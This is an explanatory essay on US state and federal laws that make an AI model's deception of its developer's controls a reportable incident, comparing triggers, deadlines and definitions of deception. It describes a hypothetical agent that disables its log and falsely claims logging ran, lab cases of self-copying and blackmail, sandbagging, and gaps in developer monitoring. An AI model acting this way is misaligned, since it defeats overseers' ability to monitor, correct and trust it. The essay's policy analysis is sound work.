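# Should AI deception against a developer's controls be a reportable incident in law?

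## Incident reporting and the controls developers place on AI models

Incident reporting is a legal duty to tell a public authority when something has gone wrong, or nearly has. Airlines, makers of medical devices and companies that hold personal data have long had this duty. Since 2025, three US states (California, New York and Illinois) have extended it to frontier developers, the companies that train the largest AI models. Their laws list four kinds of "critical safety incident" that a developer must report. Three require actual harm. The fourth, the deception clause, covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, and it can apply even when nobody has been hurt.

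In a hypothetical case, a developer gives an AI agent (a model that carries out multi-step tasks on a computer by itself) the job of tidying some test files overnight. The agent switches off the log that records its commands, tidies the files correctly, and reports in its summary that logging ran throughout. The next morning, an engineer notices the gap in the log. No data has left the company. Should the law require the company to report what happened to the government?

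### The parts of a reporting duty

California's governor asked a group of academics for advice before the state legislated. Their response, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), lists four things that a reporting system has to specify: which events count, what a report must contain, who must or may report, and who receives the reports. A working statute also has to set a deadline and define when it starts to run.

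The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) puts the duty to report on every frontier developer, meaning anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. The duty applies to companies of any size, but only a large developer, one whose corporate group had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, faces a civil penalty for failing to report. The penalty is at most $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it. Members of the public may also report incidents.

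The event or condition that makes the duty begin is the reporting trigger. In all three states it is the critical safety incident.

The states differ on when the clock starts. California allows 15 days from "discovering" the incident but does not define discovery. New York allows 72 hours from when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or knows enough to reasonably believe that one has, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Illinois also allows 72 hours from reasonable belief, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). California and Illinois both shorten the deadline to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The starting point would hardly matter for an explosion, but it might matter a good deal for deception, because an engineer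 who finds a gap in a log may need two weeks to work out whether a software fault or the agent caused it. Under a reasonable-belief standard, the clock could start partway through that inquiry, while a company could argue that under a discovery standard it starts only at the end.

Reports in California go to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), which takes them confidentially through the online portal described on its *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* page. New York has created an office inside its financial regulator to receive reports. Illinois developers report to the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general.

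Reports have modest consequences in California. Each one gives the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. The Office of Emergency Services reviews it and may pass it to the legislature, the governor or the federal government. Individual reports are exempt from the state's public records law, but from January 2027 the office must produce an annual public summary of anonymised, aggregated information. The reporting provisions do not empower the office to halt a model or order a repair. That fits the aim of Bommasani and colleagues, who want reporting to give government information it lacks and leave any further regulation for later.

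### Harm, near misses and named behaviours

A legislature can require a report only when harm has occurred. It can also extend the requirement to near misses, which are events that could have caused serious harm but did not. Or it can name a behaviour and require a report whenever that behaviour occurs.

US aviation law puts all of these on one list. *Notification and Reporting of Aircraft Accidents or Incidents and Overdue Aircraft*, part of the Code of Federal Regulations, requires an operator to immediately notify the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal accident investigator, of any accident, which it defines by death, serious injury or substantial damage to the aircraft. The operator must also report a near miss in which an aircraft flying on instruments receives a collision-avoidance instruction and has to obey it to avert a substantial risk of collision. An airline must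 also notify the board when one of its aeroplanes lands on a taxiway or the wrong runway at a public airport, even if no other aircraft was nearby.

Medical-device law handles near misses differently, by requiring manufacturers to judge what a recurrence would be likely to cause. The Code of Federal Regulations' *If I am a manufacturer, what reporting requirements apply to me?* gives a manufacturer 30 days to report a death or serious injury that its device may have caused. The same deadline applies to a malfunction that hurt nobody if a recurrence would be likely to cause death or serious injury. The manufacturer must also investigate each event and hand over whatever it could reasonably learn by testing the device.

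California's data-breach law is a clear example of a reporting duty triggered by a named event. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's summary of the law as amended in 2025, that event is an unauthorised acquisition that compromises the security of personal information. The law has no harm threshold, so a company must notify the people affected within 30 days whether or not anyone has misused their data.

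A law can require companies to report harm, near misses or specific named behaviours. Harm is comparatively easy to recognise, but a report of it comes too late to serve as a warning. To report a near miss, a company must judge what might have happened, and a company with a reason to keep quiet will tend to understate the danger. If the law names a behaviour, the company need only establish that it occurred. However, this approach produces some reports of unimportant events, and the drafters have to know in advance which behaviours are worth naming.

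Whether the company would have to report the invented agent's behaviour depends on the trigger. A harm trigger would not require a report, while a bare behaviour trigger would. Under a near-miss trigger, the company would have to assess what the agent might have done while nobody could see it. Since the job was tidying test files, the company could plausibly conclude that the agent could have done very little.

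Lawmakers can also mix the types. Article 33 of the European Union's data protection regulation, *Notification of a personal data breach to the supervisory authority*, as adopted in 2016, combines an event with a risk test. A company must report a personal data breach, where feasible within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. The deception clause also combines the two, but its default is not to report. An American developer must report a deception only if the deception demonstrates a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

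### How a developer limits and watches a model

Controls are the technical and organisational limits a developer places on what a model can do or reach. Monitoring is the logging and review, by people or other models, of what the model does and writes. Companies publish only part of how they do this. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) describe a typical arrangement at a generic developer. They drew on public material, much of it from Anthropic and OpenAI, and added assumptions where that material was incomplete. They do not claim that any one company works exactly this way.

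The generic developer runs at least some agents in a sandbox, a closed computing environment meant to keep a model away from outside systems. An agent's permissions let it run commands on an approved list, but other commands usually need a person's consent. A person also ordinarily reviews the code an agent writes before it is added to the company's own. The developer protects the model weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, with measures such as limiting outgoing data and requiring several people to approve access.

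To monitor an agent, software logs its activity and flags what looks suspicious. Further filters and automatic summaries narrow down the flagged activity, and human reviewers study a minority of cases in depth. Developers similarly monitor the models that customers use. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) describes fast classifiers that screen inputs and outputs as they pass, slower ones that re-examine whatever the fast ones flag, and periodic reviews of accumulated logs. Carlucci and colleagues question whether a 30-minute monitoring delay is short enough for an agent that acts quickly, and whether human reviewers can keep up with the volume of code that agents change. Sidhu and colleagues add that large numbers of alerts burden the people who must sort them.

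Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer or act. Overseers can read this reasoning and sometimes find an intention that the final answer leaves out. In the invented case, the reasoning might equally include or omit why the agent turned off the log, because a model can act on considerations that it never writes down.

An evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do, and is run by the developer or by outsiders it invites. Some evaluations deliberately give the model a motive and an opportunity to misbehave. The deception clause excludes deception in these evaluations because it is a test result. As Sidhu and colleagues point out, tests before release look for failures that somebody thought of, but real use produces others.

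Developers often use their models internally, to write code and help with research, well before releasing them to the public. Carlucci and colleagues consider this setting especially exposed because an agent may be able to change the developer's code and infrastructure, and possibly the systems that train and test its successors. The Californian law's reporting duty covers any of a developer's frontier models, released or not. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, large developers must also send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use.

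### Why the developer is usually the only witness

In the case of the agent and the log, the evidence is a gap in the log, the command that caused it, a false sentence in a summary and perhaps a passage of the agent's visible reasoning. All of it is stored on the company's computers. No customer has lost anything, and nobody outside the company has a reason to complain.

Most AI failures are easier to see from outside than a model's deception of its monitor. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. But people report what they notice, such as a failed service or a harmful answer, and they have nothing to report when a model misleads its monitor and then does the job well. Public databases of AI incidents don't fill this gap, because they draw mainly on press coverage. In *Message Incoming*,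 a 2024 proposal for a voluntary national reporting hub, Croxton, Robusto and colleagues judged that such databases probably catch a small fraction of events. They also asked whether a laboratory that found a dangerous capability in its model would tell the world, tell the government in confidence, or quietly patch it before release, since US law at the time had no general rule for such cases.

Even the existence of the safeguards is hard to check from outside. Carlucci and colleagues mapped what developers and regulators have published and found plenty on access controls and monitoring, but much less on who is in charge. They found no named owner in the public record for four functions, including incident reporting and the authority to pause or restrict a model. They add that the owners may well exist inside the companies.

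There are exceptions. An agent that strays into another organisation's systems may leave traces there that the organisation finds. Outside evaluators may find evidence if the developer gives them access. Employees can also speak up. California's law forbids developers to retaliate against staff responsible for managing these risks who have reasonable cause to believe the company has broken the reporting law and tell the attorney general or a federal authority.

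A reporting duty alone leaves the state dependent on the developer both to look for deception and to report it. If the deadline for reporting runs from discovery, it never starts for a company that doesn't check its logs. Bommasani and colleagues note that reports are accurate only where the reporting body has the equipment to detect the event, and that compliance with some mandatory schemes, such as those for vaccine reactions, appears to be low.

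### What counts as an "AI incident"

Aviation law defines an incident as an occurrence, short of an accident, that "affects or could affect the safety of operations". AI law has no equivalent general definition. Sidhu and colleagues reviewed the EU's AI Act, California's law and New York's, and found that each defines a narrower term than "incident" and attaches duties to that term. The meaning of "loss of control", which the Californian law also uses, is unsettled too. Carlucci and colleagues found that some writers reserve the phrase for a permanent loss of human oversight, while others apply it to a temporary lapse.

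The missing definition reflects a disagreement about whether an incident must involve harm. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of mostly rich countries whose definitions many governments borrow, counts an event only if it leads to harm, directly or indirectly. The EU's "serious incident" also requires harm to have occurred. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, accepts near harm as well. The two state laws require harm for three of their four categories, but not for the fourth, which covers deception. Sidhu and colleagues conclude that the deception clause determines whether an event that precedes any harm is reportable.

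Those who favour the wider definition argue that minor events can add up to a serious problem that no single report would reveal. Other dangerous industries systematically collect reports of near misses for this reason, but AI has no widely adopted system for doing so. Those who favour a narrower definition argue that more reports mean more work for companies and for the officials who must read them. Bommasani and colleagues warn that over-inclusive schemes in other fields have risked burying important reports among unimportant ones. They recommended that California begin with a tightly defined set of harms and widen it as evidence came in. The legislature cited their report in its findings but included a behaviour in its list of reportable incidents from the start.

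A wider definition also makes incidents harder to count. If the agent switches off the log every night for a month, that may be one incident or thirty. Sidhu and colleagues list how to treat repeated failures among the unresolved questions.

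## The wording lawmakers have chosen, from California to Congress

California's legislature first passed a duty to report AI incidents in August 2024, in a bill that did not mention deception. A clause on deception appeared in a second California bill eleven months later. By September 2025 the clause applied only if the deception demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk, and New York and Illinois later copied this wording. Of two bills introduced in Congress in 2026, one keeps the wording, while the other drops the risk condition and lists many more behaviours.

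### Autonomous behaviour and failed controls

Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, wrote both California bills. The earlier one, SB 1047, would have required developers of the most expensive models to adopt safety protocols, keep the ability to shut a model down and submit to audits. They would also have had to report any AI safety incident to the attorney general within 72 hours. The bill listed four kinds of incident: a model autonomously doing something other than what a user had requested, the theft or escape of model weights, a critical failure of technical or administrative controls, and unauthorised use of a model to cause or enable critical harm. An event counted only if it demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, which meant mass casualties, at least $500 million in damage or similarly grave harm.

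The hypothetical agent that switched off its log would fit this list fairly well, because no user had asked it to and the developer lost a safeguard. The company would have had to decide whether the episode demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, but not whether the agent had deceived anybody. An agent tidying test files gives little reason to think the risk increased. SB 1047 described the behaviour broadly and relied on the risk test to exclude minor events.

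Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He criticised it for regulating models by size and cost, regardless of where they were used, and for lacking an empirical analysis of where AI was heading. He agreed that California needed safety protocols before a catastrophe occurred. He also convened the group of academics whose report, by Bommasani and colleagues, appeared in June 2025.

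New York's legislature passed its own bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in the same month as that report. Its incident definition closely followed SB 1047's, covering autonomous behaviour that no user had requested and critical failures of controls, provided that the event gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. Developers had 72 hours to report an incident to the attorney general and the state's homeland security division. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for a Californian hearing that July, put the penalties at up to $10 million for a first violation of the transparency requirements and $30 million for a repeat.

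The committee's analysis also described the two states' definitions of an incident as similar. Both covered stolen weights and actual catastrophes, but New York's bill also listed autonomous behaviour and failed controls, while California's by then listed deception instead.

### SB 53 between July and September 2025

Until July 2025, SB 53 dealt only with whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. The state Senate passed that version 37 to 0. On 8 July, three weeks after Bommasani and colleagues published their report, Wiener added safety protocols, transparency reports and incident reporting.

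This draft contained the deception clause in almost its final form, but without the risk condition. Developers would have had to report any use of deceptive techniques against them to subvert their controls or monitoring, except in an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour. If the false sentence in the invented agent's summary counts as a deceptive technique, the company would have had 15 days to report it to the attorney general, even if the files were trivial.

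The clause was less unusual in July than it later became, because unauthorised access to model weights was also reportable without any harm, and a loss of control was reportable if it only damaged property. The committee and Wiener then agreed to add a fifth kind of incident, which would have required a developer to report the first time a model reached one of the danger thresholds in the developer's own safety protocol. They also agreed on a 24-hour deadline for reporting imminent threats to life, and on penalties that rose to $10 million for a repeated, knowing violation that created a serious risk.

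Industry groups objected to the definitions. Chamber of Progress, a technology trade association, called evasion of human control a highly abstract risk. It warned that companies could be investigated over assumptions about what a model might enable rather than what it had demonstrably done. The California Chamber of Commerce and a coalition of other trade groups said the definitions of catastrophic risk, critical safety incidents and dangerous capabilities were vague and contradictory. They asked Wiener to "eliminate vague triggers" and give companies more time to investigate. They added that a developer cannot easily report incidents in systems that other firms have built on its model and that it does not control.

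The draft of 5 September was much narrower. It added the risk condition to the deception clause, covered weight theft and loss of control only in cases involving death or bodily injury, and dropped the threshold trigger. It also directed reports to the Office of Emergency Services and lowered the maximum penalty to $1 million.

The committee explained the narrowing in a second analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), for a hearing on 11 September. It attributed the changes to "opposition concerns" and expressly listed the new harm requirement among them. It did not say who proposed the risk condition, which probably falls under its broader heading of narrowed and refined definitions. The condition looks like a response to Chamber of Progress because it depends on what a model's conduct "demonstrates", but this is an inference from the wording, and the trade groups had asked for changes to the definitions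 generally.

SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act both required evidence of increased risk. The July draft left out that test for deception, and the September draft restored it in a slightly stricter form, requiring the increase to be material.

Deception became the only kind of incident reportable without harm largely as a side effect of lawmakers narrowing the other categories. The July text would have required a company to tell the state if it discovered that a thief had copied its model weights. The September text requires this only if the theft leads to death, injury or catastrophic harm.

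The evidence before legislators came mostly from laboratories. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection told members about a test in which OpenAI's GPT-4 claimed to be a person with impaired vision to get a hired worker's help with a puzzle meant to block bots. In another experiment, a model due for replacement copied itself over its successor. In a third, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 threatened to blackmail an engineer who was about to replace it. The committee acknowledged that experts disagree considerably about the danger and that the body of evidence was small but growing. Few of its examples would trigger the clause it was considering, which was written for behavior California expected to see outside the laboratory. Researchers had built several of the tests to see whether a model would misbehave, and GPT-4 had misled a hired worker, not its developer.

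### The enacted clause and its five elements

Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, a year to the day after he vetoed SB 1047, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of an online archive of AI laws, breaks down into five elements, all of which must be present:

1. The actor is "a frontier model", meaning a general-purpose model above the law's computing threshold.
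2. The model "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer".
3. It does so "to subvert the controls or monitoring of its frontier developer".
4. This happens "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior".
5. It happens "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

The Act defines a frontier model, a frontier developer and catastrophic risk. It does not define deceptive techniques, controls, monitoring or an evaluation, so companies must decide what those terms mean until a court or regulator does. Courts must construe the Act liberally to achieve its purposes, which would help a regulator arguing for a broad reading.

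The Act also does not provide for regular revision of the clause. From 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The definition of "critical safety incident" is not on that list, so the legislature will have no scheduled prompt to revise the clause if it proves too narrow or too broad.

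California enacted the clause twice. The second version, in the state's Labor Code, covers any foundation model, including general-purpose models below the computing threshold, and helps determine which employees the whistleblower rules protect. Those rules cover staff who work on the risk of such incidents, so an engineer whose job is to catch models deceiving their monitors has a good claim to protection even if no reportable deception ever occurs. The September amendments removed contractors from the protected group, which, as the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted, leaves outside auditors and testers without protection under these rules.

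Another part of the Act covers similar behaviour without using the word "deception". A large developer must explain in its published safety framework how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk of a model "circumventing oversight mechanisms". An episode that does not meet the terms of the deception clause might still appear in one of the company's regular risk summaries to the state, but only as part of a general account, and possibly months later.

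### New York and Illinois adopt the Californian text

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would rewrite it to resemble California's law. The March 2026 amendments replaced the definition of an incident inherited from SB 1047 with California's four kinds of incident, including all five elements of the deception clause. They also cut the maximum penalties to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. New York kept its 72-hour reporting deadline.

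The change in wording narrowed New York's reporting trigger. Suppose an agent, without being told to, openly gives itself access to a company's training systems and logs the change. Under the original text, the developer would have had to report this as autonomous behaviour that nobody had requested, if it showed an increased risk of critical harm. Under the amended text, the developer has nothing to report unless someone suffers harm, because the agent deceived nobody.

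Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026 with the same clause. Law firms disagree about when its duties begin. Because the three states share a definition, a developer can assess an event once for all of them. The deadlines still differ, so a company subject to all three laws will in practice have to report within 72 hours, even though California allows 15 days.

### Congress: the same clause among wider triggers

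The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a House bill dated 22 July, comes from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. They drew it from a broader proposal, the Great American AI Act, according to *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). The bill would give frontier developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, starting when the developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred.

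The bill copies California's four kinds of incident but drops the injury requirement for two of them, unauthorised access to model weights and loss of control. It keeps the condition that a deception is reportable only if it demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. A developer would therefore have to report a loss of control that injured no one, but not a deception that did not meet that condition.

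This creates an odd overlap, because the bill does not define loss of control. A model that misleads its monitor and then acts unobserved has arguably escaped its developer's control for a time. If a temporary lapse counts, the company would have to report the deception as a loss of control even where the deception clause did not apply, and the risk condition would rarely prevent a report. If only a lasting loss counts, the condition would still exclude most deceptions. The drafters could have avoided the problem by defining loss of control or treating the two categories alike.

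A report would have greater consequences under the federal bill than in California. After a critical safety incident, the Under Secretary could order a new outside assessment of any very large developer, as defined by revenue and AI spending. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development or use of a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. Failing to report would carry a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, with each day counted as a new violation, and smaller frontier developers would be liable too. These powers make a report more useful to the government, but they also give a company a stronger reason to conclude that a deception did not demonstrate much risk.

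The FRONTIER Act would also bar states from adopting or enforcing requirements that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in several areas, including incident reporting. The bill leaves open whether an obligation that a state enacted before the federal law counts as new. A developer would surely argue that the state duties had lapsed, and a state could reply that its duty was not new. State attorneys general would keep some role either way, because they could opt in to receive the federal reports and could sue over violations.

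California's SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. It also lets the Office of Emergency Services accept compliance with a federal reporting rule in place of the state's, if the federal rule is at least substantially equivalent. The FRONTIER Act's reporting rules would probably qualify because they set a shorter deadline and cover broader categories of incidents than SB 53 does.

### Congress: a list of behaviours without a risk condition

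A month earlier, Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, had introduced the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (H.R. 9477, 2026) in the House of Representatives. The bill takes a different approach from the state laws. Its first category covers behaviour showing that a model is trying to escape human oversight, "deceive evaluators or operators", get around safeguards, avoid being shut down or altered, or gain unauthorised access. It also covers anything else that undermines operators' ability to control the model reliably. A developer would have to report such behaviour to the Secretary of Commerce within seven days of knowing, or reasonably believing, that it had occurred.

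This wording is broader than California's deception clause. It covers more than deception, so a model that openly resisted being shut down would also be included. The deceived party can be an evaluator or an operator, whereas California's clause covers only deception of the developer. An attempt is enough. Most importantly, this category has no risk condition, and the company in the invented case would have to report its agent within a week. The drawback is that it would also cover a great many minor episodes.

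The bill's evaluation exception is correspondingly narrow. Behaviour in a test is exempt from reporting only if the test was designed to elicit it and was its sole cause, the model was not in production use, and the behaviour does not indicate how the model would act in deployment. A company can disregard what it sees in such a test under the Californian clause, but under Moran's bill it would have to consider what the result implies about the model in ordinary use, and report it if the implications were worrying.

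Other categories go well beyond misbehaviour. Developers would have to report certain dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to give serious help with cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction, a requirement similar to the threshold trigger that California dropped. They would also have to report a near miss if serious harm was reasonably likely and only luck, or something else unrelated to their safeguards, prevented it. The Secretary could add categories by regulation, without a new Act. The Secretary would also decide which models the law covers, based on capability or other thresholds, whereas the states use a fixed amount of computing.

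The bill tries to encourage companies to report candidly. Nobody could use a report as evidence in court against the company that filed it, and no government could use the information in it to regulate or penalise that company, except to enforce the reporting duty or respond to a danger. The company would remain liable for the underlying event if someone proved it from independent evidence. A company that failed to report could face a penalty of up to $2 million per violation, with each day a separate offence, and the Secretary could demand records and issue subpoenas. California's law exempts incident reports from public records requests but has no comparable bar on using them against the company.

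The bill contains no clause displacing the states' reporting duties. If Congress passed it alone, a developer that caught a model in a dangerous deception could have to file four reports under two definitions.

The table compares the texts. Its second column gives only the wording relevant to a model's own behaviour or the failure of controls.

| Law or bill | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Maximum penalty and status |
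|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Unrequested autonomous behaviour or critical failure of controls, if it demonstrably increases the risk of critical harm | 72 hours | Attorney general | 10% of the cost of training compute, then 30%, where harm or imminent danger resulted; vetoed September 2024 |
| New York RAISE Act, original text | As SB 1047, with demonstrable evidence of increased risk | 72 hours | Attorney general and homeland security division | $10 million, then $30 million; replaced March 2026 |
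| California SB 53, draft of 8 July 2025 | Deception to subvert controls or monitoring, with no risk condition | 15 days | Attorney general | Amount left open; superseded |
| California SB 53, as enacted | Deception clause with risk condition | 15 days; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, a suitable authority such as the police | $1 million per violation, large developers only; in force January 2026 |
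| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Deception clause with risk condition | 72 hours | New office in the state's financial regulator | $1 million, then $3 million; in force January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Deception clause with risk condition | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | Emergency management agency and attorney general | Enacted July 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act | Deception clause with risk condition; any loss of control | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security; police for imminent danger | $1 million per violation per day; introduced July 2026 |
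| AI Incident Reporting Act | Attempts to evade oversight, deceive evaluators or operators, circumvent safeguards or resist shutdown | 7 days; sooner if serious harm is imminent | Secretary of Commerce | $2 million per violation per day; introduced June 2026 |

### The reasons lawmakers gave

California's main argument for reporting was early warning. The legislature's findings in SB 53 say timely reports keep authorities informed of "ongoing and emerging risks to public safety" and let them respond if dangerous capabilities appear. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote that reporting should help people identify and reduce potential harms before they become catastrophes. The deception clause serves this purpose better than the injury-based categories do. The risk condition works against it, because a company need not send the warning until the danger is demonstrable.

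While the bill awaited the governor's decision, *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, a press release from Senator Scott Wiener's office, called the clause a "world-first requirement" to disclose dangerous deceptive behaviour by autonomous AI systems. In the release's example, a developer has placed controls on a model to stop it from helping anyone build a biological weapon. During routine testing, the developer catches the model lying about how well those controls work. If the lie materially increases the risk of catastrophic harm, the developer must tell the state.

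The example shows the kind of case the sponsor had in mind. The deception concerns a safeguard against mass killing, so it is easier to link to catastrophe than an agent hiding a gap in a log of file changes would be. It also takes place during a test. Wiener's office evidently thought the law still covered routine testing despite the evaluation exception, even though the text does not distinguish routine tests from those designed to elicit deception.

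Transparency was the other theme in California. In July, supporters led by the Secure AI Project, one of the bill's sponsors, told the committee that companies were managing these risks with no duty to report serious incidents to anyone. The deception clause still had no risk condition when they praised the bill for its "tightly defined set of critical safety incidents". Anthropic, the only frontier developer the committee named as a supporter, argued in September that the law would formalise what it and several competitors already did. It said that without such a law, competition could tempt companies to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes.

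Moran's bill gives priority to national security. It covers models that could seriously endanger the country's security or the public, and most of its categories apply the same test. The Secretary would have to inform congressional leaders, including the chairs of both intelligence committees, of the most urgent reports within 48 hours. The bill separately addresses human control. The behaviours in its first category all weaken operators' ability to direct or stop a model, and they would be reportable even when the developer cannot yet connect them to any particular harm.

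## What counts as a deceptive technique when the deceiver is a model

In the invented case, the agent switched off its log and then falsely stated in its summary that logging had run throughout. Under the state laws, the company would have to decide whether that statement was a "deceptive technique", a phrase none of the three laws defines. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, warn that deception is "notoriously hard to define", especially where it depends on what an AI agent intended.

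A court or regulator could borrow a definition of deception from another field. Philosophers mostly ask what the deceiver was trying to do. Biologists who study animal signals ask what the sender gained, and consumer-protection lawyers ask whether a claim was likely to mislead. These tests give different answers in ordinary cases.

### Intent, function and effect

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) sets out the traditional philosophical account, on which deceiving people means intentionally causing them to believe something that the deceiver knows or thinks is false. This can be done without lying. Someone can deceive a thief by packing a suitcase to make him think the house will be empty, or deceive a listener with a carefully chosen true statement. But an attempt counts as deception only if someone ends up with a false belief.

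Requiring that the deceived party believe the falsehood suits a reporting law badly. A company that catches a false statement within seconds may never have believed it, but the state would still want to know about the attempt. A definition from psychology, which *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) adapts for language models, covers deliberate attempts "whether successful or not". The state laws can be read the same way, since they refer to a model that "uses deceptive techniques", and a model can use a technique that fails.

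Some computer scientists define a machine's intention through its behaviour. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) uses a definition of deception that Ward had developed with other colleagues. Under this definition, an agent believes a statement if it acts as though it had observed the statement to be true, and would have acted differently had it observed the opposite. It intends an outcome if that outcome is its reason for choosing one course of action over another. It deceives a second agent if it intentionally causes that agent's decision and the second agent holds a false belief that the first does not share.

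Their example is a small war game. One player has a 90% chance of being strong and is otherwise weak, and only that player knows which. It scores 2 points for escaping attack and 1 point for making the move that suits it, which is to defend if strong and retreat if weak. The opponent wants to attack only a weak player but sees only the move, so it attacks if the player retreats. A weak player scores 1 by retreating and 2 by defending, because the opponent assumes that a player who defends is strong. If the opponent could never attack, the weak player would retreat and score 3. The weak player therefore defends in order to escape attack, so the bluff counts as intentional.

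This test does not depend on what the player thought or felt. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) describes this notion of intent as behavioural, and notes that it excludes misleading someone by accident. For the agent with the log, the equivalent question is whether it would still have written the false sentence if its overseers were certain not to intervene, whatever it wrote in the summary.

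The functional definition of deception does not require intent. *Alignment of Language Agents* (Kenton, Everitt and colleagues, 2021) takes it from research on animal communication. A signal is deceptive if its apparent meaning is false, the receiver responds in a way that benefits the sender, and that response would be appropriate if the apparent meaning were true. For a model, the benefit could be a higher reward in training. Kenton and colleagues also count withholding a signal as deceptive, because people want AI systems to cooperate with them.

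Park and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, add that the false beliefs must arise systematically, as a way of promoting some outcome other than the truth. Under this functional test, a behaviour deceives overseers if it systematically produces false beliefs in them and if training or the task rewards it for doing so. Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025), in a survey also called *AI Deception*, list signs that an investigator could look for: the behaviour becomes more likely as the reward for it rises, recurs in similar situations, and changes what the receiver believes and does. Their formal definition compares the receiver's belief with the model's own, so it still requires some account of what the model believes. Kenton and colleagues avoid this requirement by comparing the signal with the facts.

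The effect-based definition comes from the Federal Trade Commission, which polices misleading advertising in the United States. Under the FTC's *Policy Statement on Deception* (1983), a representation, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect what the consumer does. The FTC (2016) restated the test in much the same terms. The test requires neither intent to deceive nor an actual victim. Adapted to AI, it would be whether an output or omission is likely to mislead a reasonable overseer about a material fact.

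Two details of the consumer rule apply well to models. The FTC judges a claim aimed at a particular group, such as doctors, by how a reasonable member of that group would understand it. A reasonable overseer would therefore be a competent engineer who knows that models make mistakes. The FTC also holds that accurate text may not make up for a false headline, because reasonable readers may look only at the headline. Similarly, an agent's false summary could be deceptive even if an accurate record accompanied it, provided that overseers ordinarily read only the summary.

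### Seven cases under each definition

The table applies the definitions to seven things a model might do while working for its developer. The intent column includes failed attempts.

| What the model does | Intent-based | Functional | Effect-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes an honest error in a report | No | No | Yes, if material |
| Cites a paper that does not exist | Only if it aims to convince and does not take the paper to be real | Only if inventions recur because they pay | Yes, if material |
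| Fakes a test result | Yes | Yes, if fakes recur because they pay | Yes |
| Stays silent about a shortcut | Only if it aims to create or keep up a false belief | Yes, if silence recurs because it pays | Only if the silence makes the rest of its account misleading |
| Deliberately does badly on a test | Yes, if it aims to make evaluators underrate it | Yes, if low scores recur because they pay | Yes, if evaluators rely on the score |
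| Falsely denies something when asked | Yes, if it had the facts | Yes, if denials recur because they pay | Yes, unless the overseer plainly has the facts |
| Exchanges messages with another agent out of overseers' sight | Disputed, unless it aims to create a false belief | Yes, if overseers wrongly assume there are none and the secrecy pays | Only if overseers have reason to think they see everything |

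Suppose an agent misreads a folder as empty and reports that it has tidied every file. It had no intent to deceive, because it acted throughout as though the folder were empty. It also gained no systematic benefit, which Kenton and colleagues require to separate deception from error. The effect-based definition still counts the report as deceptive if the untidied files matter, because a reasonable engineer would believe it. A company using that definition would have to treat every important mistake as deceptive and rely on other words in the clause, such as "to subvert", to exclude such mistakes.

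Invented citations are harder to classify. As Chen and colleagues point out, a model may make up a reference simply because it lacks access to a real one. That is an error, even if the reference happens to please the reader. They call it deception only when the model consistently exploits false references to win trust or influence decisions. The strict intent-based definition requires the model to believe the paper does not exist, but some philosophers accept a weaker condition. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a man who has no idea whether a bridge is safe convinces a woman that it is, and the bridge turns out to be dangerous. On the looser view, he has deceived her. That view would also cover a model that supplies references in order to convince, without regard to whether they exist.

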